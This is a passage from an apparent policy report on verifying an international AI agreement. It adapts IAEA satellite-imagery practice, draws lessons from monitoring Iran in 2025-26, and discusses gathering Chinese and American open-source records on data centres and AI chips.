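| Assessing open sources | Check a place that a news story or other public source mentions | Look for the building behind a tender or a local news report |
| Detecting undeclared activity | Search a region, or look for unreported work at a declared site | Search near large grid connections for missing data centres |

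Checking an inspector's report can lead to a search for undeclared work. The analyst first looks in the database for earlier images of the site. If a new image agrees with the report, the analyst files it. If it doesn't, the analyst starts to look for changes or undeclared work. Andersson advised the IAEA to begin with checks and add searches later, so that inspectors would get something practical early and could comment on it.

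Andersson proposed a team of four. One expert would compile dossiers on particular questions, mostly at the request of the inspection divisions. Another would prepare maps and reference material for inspectors to take into the field. A third would look for changes and undeclared facilities, sometimes on the unit's own initiative. The fourth would buy images and run the database, and would lead the team because that job involved most of the budget and the outside contacts. He put the minimum at three people because no one person was likely to have all the necessary skills. His plan assumed about 240 images a year for some 145 investigations, at a cost of roughly $1.5 million.

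Suppliers would do much of the routine work. The IAEA would choose a few companies by open tender, and they would book satellite time, keep trying until they had a cloud-free picture, correct its geometry and brightness, and deliver it. The companies would bear the risk of bad weather, and large orders would lower prices. This arrangement suited firms like Andersson's, so that part of his advice deserves some caution.

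Andersson had less to gain from his advice to keep the next step in-house. An operator can bring out the useful details in an image only by knowing what the objects in it should look like. Andersson thought a skilled IAEA operator would probably do this better than someone trained only in general image processing. He did not test the claim, but he called the in-house team the most valuable part of the unit.

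In the blueprint's hypothetical case, newspapers report that a country called Alphaland has built a secret nuclear site near a small town. The unit has no images of the area, so it orders two from suppliers' archives, one at 10-metre resolution and an older one at 30-metre resolution. They arrive within 48 hours. Analysts align them with maps and look for unusually large buildings and for pale patches where digging has exposed bare soil.

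About 20 kilometres from the town, the analysts find two building complexes, each about 500 metres square, and a runway that has grown from about 800 to 1,200 metres since the older image was taken. Only the older image includes heat data, and it shows no warm water in the nearby river. Warm water might have pointed to a reactor. The IAEA then asks Alphaland for an explanation and orders sharper pictures from two operators, in case cloud spoils one set. The analysts think a nuclear site is a strong possibility but cannot tell what type it is. Andersson wrote the story to show how the method works.

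Andersson did not settle whether the IAEA should have one central team or a team in each division. A central team would cost least and keep everyone busy, but its members would handle material on every state, and the IAEA tried to keep such information within the division responsible for that state. Separate teams would solve this problem but duplicate staff. He advised the agency to decide after a first phase of 6 to 12 months, in which analysts and at least five inspectors would work together on pilot studies. A second phase of one to two years would follow, and the unit would be in full operation after three years.

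In training, inspectors would take a three-week course on images, and image analysts would spend three weeks learning how inspectors work. Both groups would then train together for five weeks, spread over about two years. An AI inspectorate that copied this timetable would not have a fully working imagery team for its first three years. Hiring experienced interpreters could speed this up, but they would still need time with inspectors who knew data centres.

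### Altered pictures and revealing orders

Andersson listed three ways to falsify an image before it reached the IAEA: changing the pixels to remove an object, moving an object to the wrong place, or putting a false date on the picture. A false date could do particular harm in AI work because a developer can build a large data centre within a year or two. A ten-month-old picture sold as new might show an empty field where a row of halls now stands.

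He proposed two checks. The unit could buy a sample of matching images from a different satellite and company and compare them. Its staff could also visit the supplier unannounced, reprocess the raw satellite data and see whether the result matched the delivered image. The first check only works if the companies are independent, since two resellers of the same satellite's data would pass on the same fault.

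The orders are also sensitive. Andersson wanted suppliers to vet their staff, work in secure premises and tell only a few employees that the IAEA was the customer. An AI inspectorate could also order more than it needs, as suggested earlier for research contracts. This takes less work with images than with documents, because staff can ignore the parts of a picture that don't interest them. A request for a new high-resolution picture is harder to disguise, since the company has to know where to point the satellite. Regular orders for pictures of dozens of ordinary data centres would help to hide an urgent one.

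### What the IAEA built

The IAEA later created an imagery unit. Quevenco (2016), in *Completing the picture*, describes the work when it belonged to the State Infrastructure Analysis Section, headed by Karen Steinmaus. The section routinely used images to check that states' information was accurate and complete, plan inspections, follow changes at nuclear sites, and look for undeclared activities. These uses are close to those in the blueprint.

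The number of images can rise sharply in an emergency. On the afternoon of 11 March 2011, after the earthquake that led to the Fukushima nuclear accident, the safeguards department began collecting pictures of Japanese nuclear sites. It had acquired 157 by the end of May, whereas Andersson had planned for 240 in a year. The first pictures showed damage at several sites, and the worst soon proved to be at Fukushima Daiichi. A crisis service provided 130 of the images free, but an inspectorate could not count on free pictures of a suspected secret site.

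By 2016 commercial suppliers offered radar images, infrared images and video as well as ordinary photographs. Radar can record the ground at night and through cloud, and infrared sensors pick up heat. Quevenco presents all three as promising additions to the analysts' methods.

In North Korea, where the IAEA could not inspect, analysts used images to follow the nuclear site at Yongbyon and kept a detailed plan up to date in case inspectors were allowed back. An AI inspectorate could do the same for a state that had suspended visits. Steinmaus said images mattered most for places the IAEA could not enter. From June 2025, those places included much of Iran's nuclear programme.

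### Iran without inspectors

Iran declared a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. IAEA inspectors planned to examine it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors. The IAEA (2025) reported to its Board that it had lost access to every safeguarded facility except the Bushehr nuclear power plant and was following developments through commercial satellite images and open sources.

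Inspectors regained some access that autumn. Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board on 19 November that inspectors had visited many of the facilities the attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). They still had no access to the bombed sites.

The most worrying material was uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the bombing began, and had verified all but 8 kg. Some was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In late October 2025 Grossi told the Associated Press that satellite images showed no sign of faster enrichment, but that the agency had detected renewed movement at nuclear sites (PBS, *IAEA chief says Iran isn't actively enriching uranium*, 2025).

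IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that on 6 February 2026 the agency told Iran that images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels. It asked to inspect the complex and verify the material inside. Iran repeated its position the same day. It had written on 2 February that attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections impracticable. On 27 February, Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that the agency had also seen regular activity at bombed enrichment sites but did not know its purpose. The United States and Israel attacked again the next day, and the agency stopped its verification work in Iran.

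The traffic gave the agency a specific question to ask but revealed almost nothing about the uranium. The vehicles might have been taking material away, clearing rubble, blocking the entrance or supplying guards. An ordinary satellite photograph cannot show what is inside a closed lorry or a tunnel. Counting the vehicles would not have helped much, since a single lorry could easily carry 440.9 kg.

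In its June 2026 report, the IAEA said it could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Its latest estimate was still for 13 June 2025, based on information from Iran, earlier inspections and operating records.

Images were much more useful for assessing damage. On 3 March 2026 analysts saw that the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz were damaged. The first message from Iran about attacks on that site in the IAEA's list came nine days later. Iran reported an attack on its heavy water plant at Khondab on 27 March, and two days later the agency confirmed from images that the plant was severely damaged. At Bushehr, analysts identified a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor. All of these buildings were above ground, and the analysts knew where to look.

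Satellite images may not be enough to find a hidden site. Iran declared an enrichment plant in June 2025, but seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know its exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to the Reuters report *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. The agency knew its city, but satellite images had not settled the matter. An AI inspectorate looking for an undeclared underground data centre would start with less information.

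On 27 October 2026, Grossi told the UN Security Council that the agency had identified no work to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities (The Straits Times, *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites*, 2026). The agency had no inspectors at those sites, so it presumably relied heavily on satellite images. The finding is more convincing for buildings above ground, where repairs need cranes and deliveries that images can show, than for tunnels.

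Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September. But in November the IAEA still could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* in Hürriyet Daily News.

### When a supplier stops selling

The 2026 war also showed that a supplier can refuse to sell images. Andersson's security advice deals with altered images and leaked orders but not with this risk. In March 2026 the American company Planet Labs imposed a 14-day delay on its images of the Middle East. On 4 April it said it would withhold images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely, going back to 9 March, according to a Reuters report in ARY News' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026). Planet said the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do this, and that its earlier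 delay was meant to stop adversaries from using the pictures to attack the United States and its allies.

Vantor, the other large American supplier, also restricted imagery of parts of the Middle East. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* reported that Vantor's controls can limit who may request new images or buy old ones. Vantor told Gohd, in *'It probably will start a precedent'*, that no specific government request had prompted the controls. An inspectorate could therefore lose access through a company's own decision as well as a government's.

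Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told the Columbia Journalism Review that he understood the worry about targeting but found the case for an indefinite restriction weak. By July, Planet had restored access to its Iranian images but still limited those of most of the Middle East, including Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026). At the end of November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported, in Hungarian, that suppliers were withholding images of the war at Washington's request.

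The IAEA does not seem to have lost access to satellite images immediately. It confirmed the damage at Khondab within two days, while Planet was delaying its images by two weeks, so it must have had another supplier or an exemption. The last dated image in its June report is from 29 March, six days before Planet announced the longer restriction. The timing may be a coincidence, because the agency had no reason to list images that showed nothing new.

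The country with the most leverage over an AI inspectorate's image suppliers may also be a party to the agreement. The US government asked American companies to withhold pictures of a war, and in a dispute over data centres it could ask them to withhold pictures of American or allied sites. China could put similar pressure on Chinese companies. Checking one company's pictures against another's, as Andersson proposed, would not help if the same government could pressure both.

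The inspectorate could reduce this risk by keeping contracts with suppliers in several countries and storing its own copy of every image it buys. It should also order images of important sites on a regular schedule, since a missed picture cannot be taken later. The treaty could forbid parties to restrict sales to the inspectorate, much as arms-control treaties protect states' own satellites from interference. Governments would probably insist on an exception for war, which would need a time limit to avoid a repeat of the indefinite restriction on Iran.

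### What a picture shows of a data centre

An image of a data centre under construction shows cleared ground, foundations, new halls, a substation and power lines. Later pictures show cooling equipment and often backup generators or gas turbines. The inspectorate can use a series of images to date each stage and check when a state should have reported the site.

Analysts can use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the site is built to use. Almost all the electricity that computers consume turns into heat, which the operator has to release outdoors, usually through rows of fans, chillers or cooling towers on the roof or beside the halls. If the image is sharp enough to count the units, the analyst can make a rough calculation:

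power ≈ number of cooling units × heat each unit can remove × share of units needed at full load

Suppose a site has 60 units that can each remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, and the operator keeps a fifth of them in reserve. These numbers are invented for illustration. The estimate is 60 × 1.5 × 0.8, or 72 megawatts. At the earlier rate of 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips, that is enough for about 72,000 chips.

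The count of 60 may be exact, but the other two numbers are partly guesswork. If each unit removes 1 megawatt and the operator keeps 30 per cent in reserve, the estimate is 42 megawatts. If each removes 2 megawatts and the reserve is 10 per cent, it is 108. The upper figure is more than two and a half times the lower one, even with a correct count. Converting power into a number of chips adds another error. If newer chips need 2 kilowatts each, including their share of the cooling and other equipment, 72 megawatts would supply 36,000 of them.

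Other evidence can narrow the range. The substation sets a rough ceiling on the power a site can draw from the grid, and the generators give another clue if the operator has installed enough to run the whole site. Documents help most, because a permit may list the electrical load or the model of cooling unit. Epoch AI uses both documents and images, so an error rate measured on the sites it tracks would understate the error for a secret site with few documents.

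Even a good power estimate does not show that a site is for AI, because ordinary cloud services and cryptocurrency mines also need large halls, heavy power supplies and a lot of cooling. AI computers usually use more power per square metre than ordinary servers, so a small building with a lot of cooling equipment is suspicious. But it could also be a cryptocurrency mine, and an owner can replace the machines inside without changing the exterior.

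Images show even less about what the chips compute. A building looks the same whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Infrared images might show that the cooling plant is running, but a busy site is not in itself a breach. The IAEA had the same problem at the Isfahan tunnels, where its analysts could see activity outside but not its purpose.

Small sites are also hard to identify. With the assumptions above, 10,000 chips need about eight cooling units and 1,000 chips need one. A factory or a hospital could easily have a single unit of that size. Searching a whole country for such equipment would produce a huge number of false alarms, even if software did the first pass. For small clusters, analysts would need a document that led them to an address, such as a Chinese procurement notice, before an image could help much.

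### Who should interpret the pictures

Andersson wanted interpretation done in-house mainly because his analysts would know nuclear facilities, which made sense for an agency full of nuclear inspectors. A new AI inspectorate would have few people who could recognise a particular chiller from above. Many people with that skill work at research institutes such as Epoch AI or for companies that design data centres. At first the inspectorate might have to recruit some of them, or pay outsiders to interpret images of publicly known sites. Its own staff would still have to compare images with declarations and handle pictures of suspected sites.

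The inspectorate could use its first visits to test the accuracy of its power estimates. Before each visit to a declared data centre, an analyst would estimate its power from images alone, and an outside institute could do the same. Inspectors would then get the real figure from the site's electrical equipment and meters. After 30 visits the inspectorate would know how far off each group's estimates tended to be, and how the error varied with the type of cooling. An outside researcher with only the owner's public statements to check against cannot measure this nearly as well.

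It would also help staff decide when to question a state. If the estimates were usually within 40 per cent of the true figure, a letter would be justified when a site declared at 50 megawatts appeared to have cooling for 150, but not when it appeared to have cooling for 60.

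## Collecting Chinese-language information

Documents that lead analysts to small clusters of AI chips in China will usually be in Chinese, and some may be on county government websites that few outsiders read. China has one of the two largest AI industries, so finding and reading these documents would be a large part of the inspectorate's open-source work.

The volume of material is a reason to use contractors. In 2024 C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents for The New York Times and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. At one minute per document, the reading would take about 1,670 hours, or most of one person's working year. A small unit with three people who read Chinese could not do that often. But access to sources depends partly on the country the reader is in, and people who collect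 inside China run legal risks that an inspectorate might not want to pass on to a contractor.

### What the records show

The table lists the main Chinese sources, with the nearest American source for each, since the unit would have to study both countries.

| Chinese source | What it can show | What it leaves open | Nearest American source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | Buyer, price, chip model, delivery date | Whether the goods arrived | Federal, state and university tenders |
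| Local investment approvals | Site, owner, cost, planned equipment | Whether anyone built it | County planning and building permits |
| Energy reviews and environmental filings | Expected electricity use, substations, backup generators | What the machines compute | State air permits, utility filings |
| Company registries | Owners, directors, new lines of business | Who is really in control | State company registers, which often omit owners |
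| Stock-exchange filings | Large contracts and spending | Anything at unlisted firms | Filings with the securities regulator |
| The cyberspace regulator's lists of AI services | Provider and name of each registered service | Models that nobody offers to the public | None |
| Papers and theses | Chips a research team used | Unpublished work | Papers and theses |
| Recruitment sites | Skills and chip models a firm works with, and where | How many machines it has | Recruitment sites |
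| WeChat accounts of firms and local governments | Groundbreakings, openings, photographs | How much is exaggeration | Local news, company posts |

Procurement notices are the most specific source. In December 2025, Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips* drew on more than 100 tenders and academic papers. A firm owned by the government of Binhai county, in Jiangsu province, had asked for 48 servers containing 384 H200 chips by the end of the year. In Hubei, a company filed plans to install 128 H200 servers for the telecoms group China Unicom at a cost of 307 million yuan. That is about 2.4 million yuan per server, with all other project costs included. An analyst who knew the going price could use such figures to spot a project too cheap to be real.

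Tenders also show purchases of domestic chips. Ferra.ru's *China Mobile отказалась от ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и закупила аналоги Huawei* (February 2026) described a notice posted on China's state procurement system. China Mobile had signed a contract worth about $22 million for a new data centre that would use Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The tender limited imported equipment.

Energy reviews could help most with small sites. Chinese rules issued in 2023 generally require a review for new projects expected to use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. That is an average of about 570 kilowatts, enough for roughly 570 chips at one kilowatt each. But local authorities do not always publish the results, and presumably would not publish them for a secret project.

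### Thirty-nine projects in the western desert

The best-known investigation built on such records, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* (July 2025), began with investment approvals. According to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai approved 39 data-centre projects in the last quarter of 2024.

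The reporters then used the approvals, tenders and company filings to find out which chips each operator planned to install. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that the energy company Nyocor, for example, planned 625 servers with about 5,000 H100 chips, starting with 250 servers. The projects together called for more than 115,000 H100 and H200 chips. About 70 per cent of the computing capacity, or some 80,500 chips, was planned for a single compound in Yiwu county, Xinjiang. At one kilowatt per chip, that compound would need about 80 megawatts.

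By June 2025 at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services. Building was under way in Yiwu, where a solar power tower already stood. Eight data-centre operators there ignored or refused Bloomberg's interview requests, or agreed and then cancelled. The Xinjiang government and the industry ministry in Beijing did not reply.

US rules banned the sale of the chips to China without a licence, and nothing in the documents showed how the companies would get them. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so, or that smaller numbers had gone to central sites. Two senior officials from the Biden administration estimated that China had about 25,000 restricted chips, while the MIRI researchers estimated that between 100,000 and one million H100s had been smuggled in. These national estimates are too far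 apart to show whether the Xinjiang plans were realistic.

The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that companies told local governments they meant to install these chips, and that some of them started building. They may have overstated their plans to get the 20 per cent discount on electricity that Xinjiang was offering investors. Nvidia similarly told Bloomberg that posting inquiries about restricted chips is not the same as building a data centre.

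An inspectorate could still use a list like this. If the agreement required states to declare planned data centres, staff would check all 39 projects against China's declaration and ask about any that were missing. They would check whether China had reported the chips, not whether the chips had been supplied in breach of US export rules. The inspectorate would need to say so clearly, or China could reasonably accuse it of enforcing US law.

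### A serial number in a loan document

A later case got much closer to the hardware. On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported on a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project, in a story The Straits Times carried as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Huang founded Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that US authorities are investigating over possible chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

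The key document was a lender's filing, which showed that the company Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan from a Shanghai bank with computer equipment as collateral. Reporters entered the equipment's serial number, listed in the filing, into a public warranty database, which identified the product as a rack made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. The model name matched a GB300 NVL72, which holds 72 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. The United States has always required a licence to ship these chips to China.

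Other public records filled in the background:

- A company database showed that Shuoyao and another firm at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, both added "imports and exports" to their registered business in February 2024.
- Recruitment notices showed Shuoyao looking for engineers to work on H100 and H200 chips, at an office complex about half a kilometre from the site.
- A customs record of May 2025 showed Kezhan receiving an $11 million shipment flown in from Malaysia. The paperwork called the goods "storage chassis", but the product code was the one for computing servers, and the price was $264,108 each. At that price the shipment held about 42 units.

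Each record is weak evidence alone, but the customs record carries more weight because its description conflicts with its code and price. Construction plans supplied another clue, a ratio of computing power to electricity that would be very hard to achieve with Chinese chips.

The reporters could not establish how the rack reached China, how much of the site was finished or what mix of servers it would hold. Local media had described a design for as many as 800,000 servers, but the filings cover only equipment that borrowers pledged as collateral. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought the rack. The Straits Times also notes that Kezhan disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, which made them harder to trace. Even with a serial number, only a visit could confirm that the rack is where the borrower said.

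To do this, Bloomberg's reporters had to read Chinese, know that lenders file lists of collateral, and recognise a suspicious customs code. An AI inspectorate could hire people with those skills. If the agreement required states to register their chips, the inspectorate's staff could then look up the serial number in China's register, so Gigabyte's silence would matter less.

### What a reader abroad can open

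Both investigations depended on records that outsiders could reach, and some Chinese sources have become harder to reach since 2022. China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) is the country's largest academic database and holds an estimated 90 per cent or more of China's scholarly publications. According to the Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023), CNKI suspended foreign downloads of theses, conference papers, patents and statistics from 1 April 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had been investigating CNKI since June 2022. According to South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing*, the regulator's stated reason was that the database held "sensitive information" about major projects and core technologies, which is the sort of information an AI inspectorate would be looking for.

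The suspension lasted about a year. California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* records that the University of California began to regain access in mid-March 2024 and had the theses back by April. Under an agreement that gave states 90 days to update their registers, an inspectorate without these theses for a year would have missed four rounds of checking.

Company records have also become harder to reach from abroad. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) lists the company database Qichacha and the financial data service Wind among the platforms that cut off foreign access in 2022 and 2023. In November 2025, another company database, Aiqicha, was displaying a notice that it did not support access from outside mainland China.

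Brussee also measured access to government websites. In November 2025 he tried to open all 13,508 of them through home internet connections in 14 places, including Shanghai for comparison, with up to three attempts at each site. The share that opened normally was 91.3 per cent from Shanghai, 66.4 per cent from Hong Kong and 64.9 per cent from Taiwan. It was below half everywhere else, ranging from 49.7 per cent in South Africa to 46.7 per cent in the Netherlands. An analyst in The Hague could therefore open about half as many sites as one in Shanghai.

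Deliberate blocking stopped up to a tenth of the connection attempts. Between 38 and 40 per cent timed out, which Brussee attributes mostly to slow and badly connected networks inside China. A diplomatic complaint about censorship would therefore be wrong in most cases.

The deliberate blocks affect places an inspectorate would want to study. Anhui province, with more than 60 million people, has consistently blocked foreign web visitors since October 2022. Some departments of the Xinjiang government also block them, as does the city of Hefei, where Reuters found a state-run AI institute seeking a server with eight H200 chips. The Supreme People's Court closed its Chinese-language website to foreign IP addresses in September 2023.

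Brussee found no sign of a national plan. He thinks local officials are reacting to how Beijing grades them. A website automatically fails its inspection if it leaks state secrets or causes serious public criticism, and the result can affect an official's promotion. Inspectors also test whether pages load within 15 seconds, but not from abroad. An official who keeps a website open to foreign visitors therefore takes a risk and gains nothing. Brussee calls the evidence for this explanation circumstantial, though it fits the patchwork he found.

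The trend may have continued. *China's 'Reverse Firewall'* (Li, June 2026) reported that the websites of three ministries were unreachable from many foreign locations. One was the Ministry of Natural Resources, which handles land use and could therefore hold records of data-centre sites. Li writes for The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, and the report relies on unnamed technical specialists, so an inspectorate would want to repeat the test.

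Records can also change after somebody uses them. A 2022 UN human rights office report on Xinjiang drew heavily on Chinese government websites. According to Brussee, the authorities then took several of those sources offline and later restored them without the sensitive parts. An AI inspectorate should expect the same after its first letter to Beijing, and should save dated copies of all its sources before sending it.

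### The people who do the collecting

Private researchers have found ways around these barriers. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) describes researchers using virtual private networks, which make a foreign computer appear to be in China, and paying sellers on the shopping site Taobao for restricted records. An international body could hardly do the same, because a record bought from an anonymous reseller has no reliable history and the inspectorate would have to explain to China how it got the record.

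Many Chinese social media platforms require a phone number with a Chinese country code, which is linked to the owner's identity card. Open Technology Fund's *Blocked by Numbers* (2024) describes this system as an effective barrier to users overseas. If the mandate bars accounts under false names, an analyst who needed an account would have to use a real identity. Every search would then be traceable to that person, who might have relatives in China.

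Collecting information inside the country is more dangerous. A revision of China's counter-espionage law, which took effect on 1 July 2023, extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to other documents and data that bear on national security and interests, without specifying exactly what those are. In March 2023, before the revision took effect, the authorities in Beijing detained five Chinese employees of the Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm. The firm said two years later that all five had been released.

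Collecting Chinese documents may be legally risky even when they are public. Brussee explains that information can count as a state secret in China without being labelled as one if it could relate to national security. In 2022 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for measures to stop secrets leaking through "data aggregation", in which harmless items are combined into something revealing. An open-source unit combines information in this way, so an analyst who put together a permit, a tender and a job advertisement might break the law even if none of the three was secret.

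The inspectorate should not ask anyone in China to collect information for it unless the treaty protects them. Staff with immunity would be safer than a contractor's researchers, though states often grant less immunity to staff who are their own citizens. Moving the work to Hong Kong would give readers better access, but Chinese national-security law applies there too. Access from Taiwan is nearly as good, but Beijing would not accept it as a base.

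### Staff, translation centres and machines

Chinese-reading staff at headquarters could see declarations and also search in Chinese. They could find documents that someone relying on translations might not know to request, such as the lists of collateral that lenders file. But there would be few of them, and from Europe they can open only about half of the Chinese government websites.

A contracted centre, like the British-funded one for East Asia, could read far more. Stanford University's DigiChina project is a looser model. Its director, Graham Webster, said in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* that it had run for about eight years as a network of people at different institutions who translated and explained Chinese laws and policy documents. Such a network can draw on many kinds of expertise, but an inspectorate that needed 300 tenders read within days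 would want a single managed team.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has shown that a university team can combine translation with the analysis of tenders. It publishes English translations of Chinese policy documents, and for a 2021 study its researchers examined nearly 350 AI contracts awarded by the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies. But CSET exists largely to inform American policy, and China would be unlikely to accept it as an international body's main reader of Chinese documents. C4ADS would be even harder to defend, because in announcing the procurement study it promised further work to "undermine China's access" to products that enable surveillance. Even if the study is accurate, China would quote that phrase repeatedly in council meetings. Institutes in Singapore or Switzerland might have less experience but would be easier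 to defend.

Machine translation could let a small team survey far more material than it could read. The main danger is that a fluent translation will mislead an analyst about one detail, such as a location. For example, the compound in the Bloomberg investigation is in Yiwu county in Xinjiang, but a much better-known Yiwu is in Zhejiang province, more than 2,500 kilometres away. The names are written with different Chinese characters but spelled the same in English, so an analyst working only from a translation could order satellite pictures of the wrong place.

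Numbers are also easy to mistranslate. Chinese expresses large numbers in units of 10,000, so 115,000 chips would appear as 11.5 of these units, and a conversion error could change the total tenfold. Chinese also uses different counting words for servers and for the cards that carry chips. If a translation confuses the two, the chip count can be wrong by a factor of eight.

Reuters' account of a tender in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, may contain an error of this kind. It describes a planned computing centre of 20,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second), with more than 8,000 H200 chips, 12,000 smaller Nvidia chips and 4,500 servers fitted with Huawei's Ascend 910C. If each server held eight Huawei chips at about 0.8 petaflops each, the servers alone would supply nearly 29,000 petaflops, more than the whole centre. If 4,500 is the number of chips, they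 would supply about 3,600 petaflops, which fits within the total. The original tender may contain the mistake or use another measure of speed, and someone would have to read it in Chinese to find out.

The number of chips implied by a capacity figure also depends on the measure used. Tom's Hardware reports that an existing data centre in Xinjiang offers 24,000 petaflops, said to equal about 12,000 H100s. That works out at two petaflops per chip, which is the H100's speed with 8-bit numbers. With more precise 16-bit numbers it manages about one, so the same announcement could describe 24,000 chips. Even a perfect translation may not settle which is meant, because the announcement may omit the measure.

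Chinese investment rules distinguish projects that officials have approved from those that developers have only registered with them (*bei'an*). English accounts often call both "approved", which makes registered projects sound more advanced than they are.

These examples show where to put the human checks. Machines could translate everything, and someone who reads Chinese would then check four facts in any document that looked relevant: the place, the number of chips, the unit of that number, and the stage of the project. Before an analyst used a document in a question to a state, a second reader would translate the important passage independently. The inspectorate could measure its error rate by having people and machines extract the same four facts from each of 200 tenders and counting the disagreements. It would be sensible to repeat the test each time the software changed, because the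 old error rate would no longer apply. The software that sorts documents beforehand needs a separate test.

### A duty to keep public records open

None of these methods works if a page will not load. The agreement could therefore require each party to keep certain public records accessible to the inspectorate. An annex would list the sources covered, such as the national procurement platform, the register of investment projects, the company registry and the energy reviews for data centres.

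The duty would have to cover slow connections as well as deliberate blocks, since slow connections cause most of the failures. China could comply without rebuilding its networks, either by admitting a short list of the inspectorate's internet addresses or by sending the inspectorate a complete copy of the named records every month. The first option would let Beijing keep other foreigners out, which might make it easier to accept. The second is technically more reliable but would let the state edit the records before sending them. The inspectorate's resident staff in China could catch some of this editing by opening a random sample of the same pages and comparing them with the copy.

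Brussee's method could be used to test compliance. Every month the inspectorate would try to open the same few hundred web pages at its headquarters and at an office inside the country. If 91 per cent opened inside the country and 47 per cent outside, as in his comparison of Shanghai and the Netherlands, the state would have to explain the gap. Pages that fail to open in both places are probably broken rather than blocked.

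A state could comply by leaving the website open but publishing less on it. The agreement could require parties to keep publishing the same kinds of record as on the day they signed, though a government could still leave out the details that matter. Analysts would also have to track how much is published. If a province went from publishing 400 notices about computing projects one year to 40 the next, the drop would justify asking the government for an explanation, even if the website were still fully accessible.

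Chinese officials would have reason to resist this duty, because they worry about foreigners combining public data and it would guarantee one foreign body the right to do so. Local officials would also need protection from punishment when the inspectorate used something they had published. Otherwise they would follow the incentives Brussee describes and publish as little as they could. China might accept the duty if the United States did too, because the United States also blocks visitors from mainland China and Hong Kong from some of its government and military websites.

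If the duty failed, analysts would have much less information, but still some. *Improving Data Access and Credibility in Low-Information Environments*, a paper for an IAEA safeguards symposium, proposes that analysts of North Korea combine state propaganda with satellite images, official photographs and third-party reports. China publishes far more than North Korea. Its local governments like to announce large computing projects, and analysts could probably still read those announcements after losing access to the formal records.

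### Chinese analysts and American records

A unit that studied China without Chinese colleagues would make avoidable mistakes and would struggle to convince Beijing that it was fair. Chinese researchers already take part in work on verification, such as the paper by Shih and colleagues on how to advance "mutually trusted" research and development for verifying AI commitments. Cooperation could begin with agreeing on methods, which is easier than searching for a government's undeclared sites. Chinese universities could help write a glossary of technical terms, compile the test set of tenders and check machine translations of them, without anyone having to look for secret data centres in their own country.

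The inspectorate should also recruit Chinese citizens itself, rather than accept their government's nominees. It could pair them with analysts from other countries, so that each review of China or the United States had readers from both. Some Chinese staff may not want to work on suspected sites in China, because of the law or pressure on their families. The unit should let them decline without harming their careers, and offer American staff the same choice about American sites.

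American records are easier to open from abroad, but they are also scattered. The United States has about 3,100 counties, many of which handle their own building permits, and some of their records are available only in person. Data-centre developers often buy land through companies with unfamiliar names and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. An analyst would have to work out that an obscure firm in Ohio belonged to a large AI company, the same task as tracing the owners of Shanghai Kezhan.

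If the unit applied the same thresholds to China and the United States, a tender for 384 chips would prompt the same search in Jiangsu as in Texas. The Chinese search could take much longer, because an analyst in Europe may need a day to open a Chinese record and ten minutes to open an American one.

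## Tools for collecting, sorting and checking information

Even if analysts could see every Chinese and American record, they would still have to find the few useful documents among the thousands that governments, companies and newspapers publish each day. For a similar problem, the IAEA uses OSIS, an internal database its analysts have been filling since the mid-1990s. An AI inspectorate could copy much of the design but would have to be more careful about whose software it ran.

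### How OSIS works

OSIS starts from a list of keywords about nuclear materials, nuclear technology and the fuel cycle (the steps from uranium mining to the disposal of used fuel). According to Krawec, the software searches the web for these terms and copies what it finds. It collects news reports, government publications, company announcements, scientific papers, blog and social media posts, photographs, video and audio. New items arrive twice a day.

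The software tags each item with the country, the facility, the author or publisher, and the stage of the fuel cycle. It also ranks items by their predicted relevance to the IAEA's work. Each analyst reviews the new items for an assigned set of countries, confirming or discarding each one and correcting wrong tags. Krawec says this takes an analyst between five minutes and an hour a day. The confirmed items go into the annual reviews of states.

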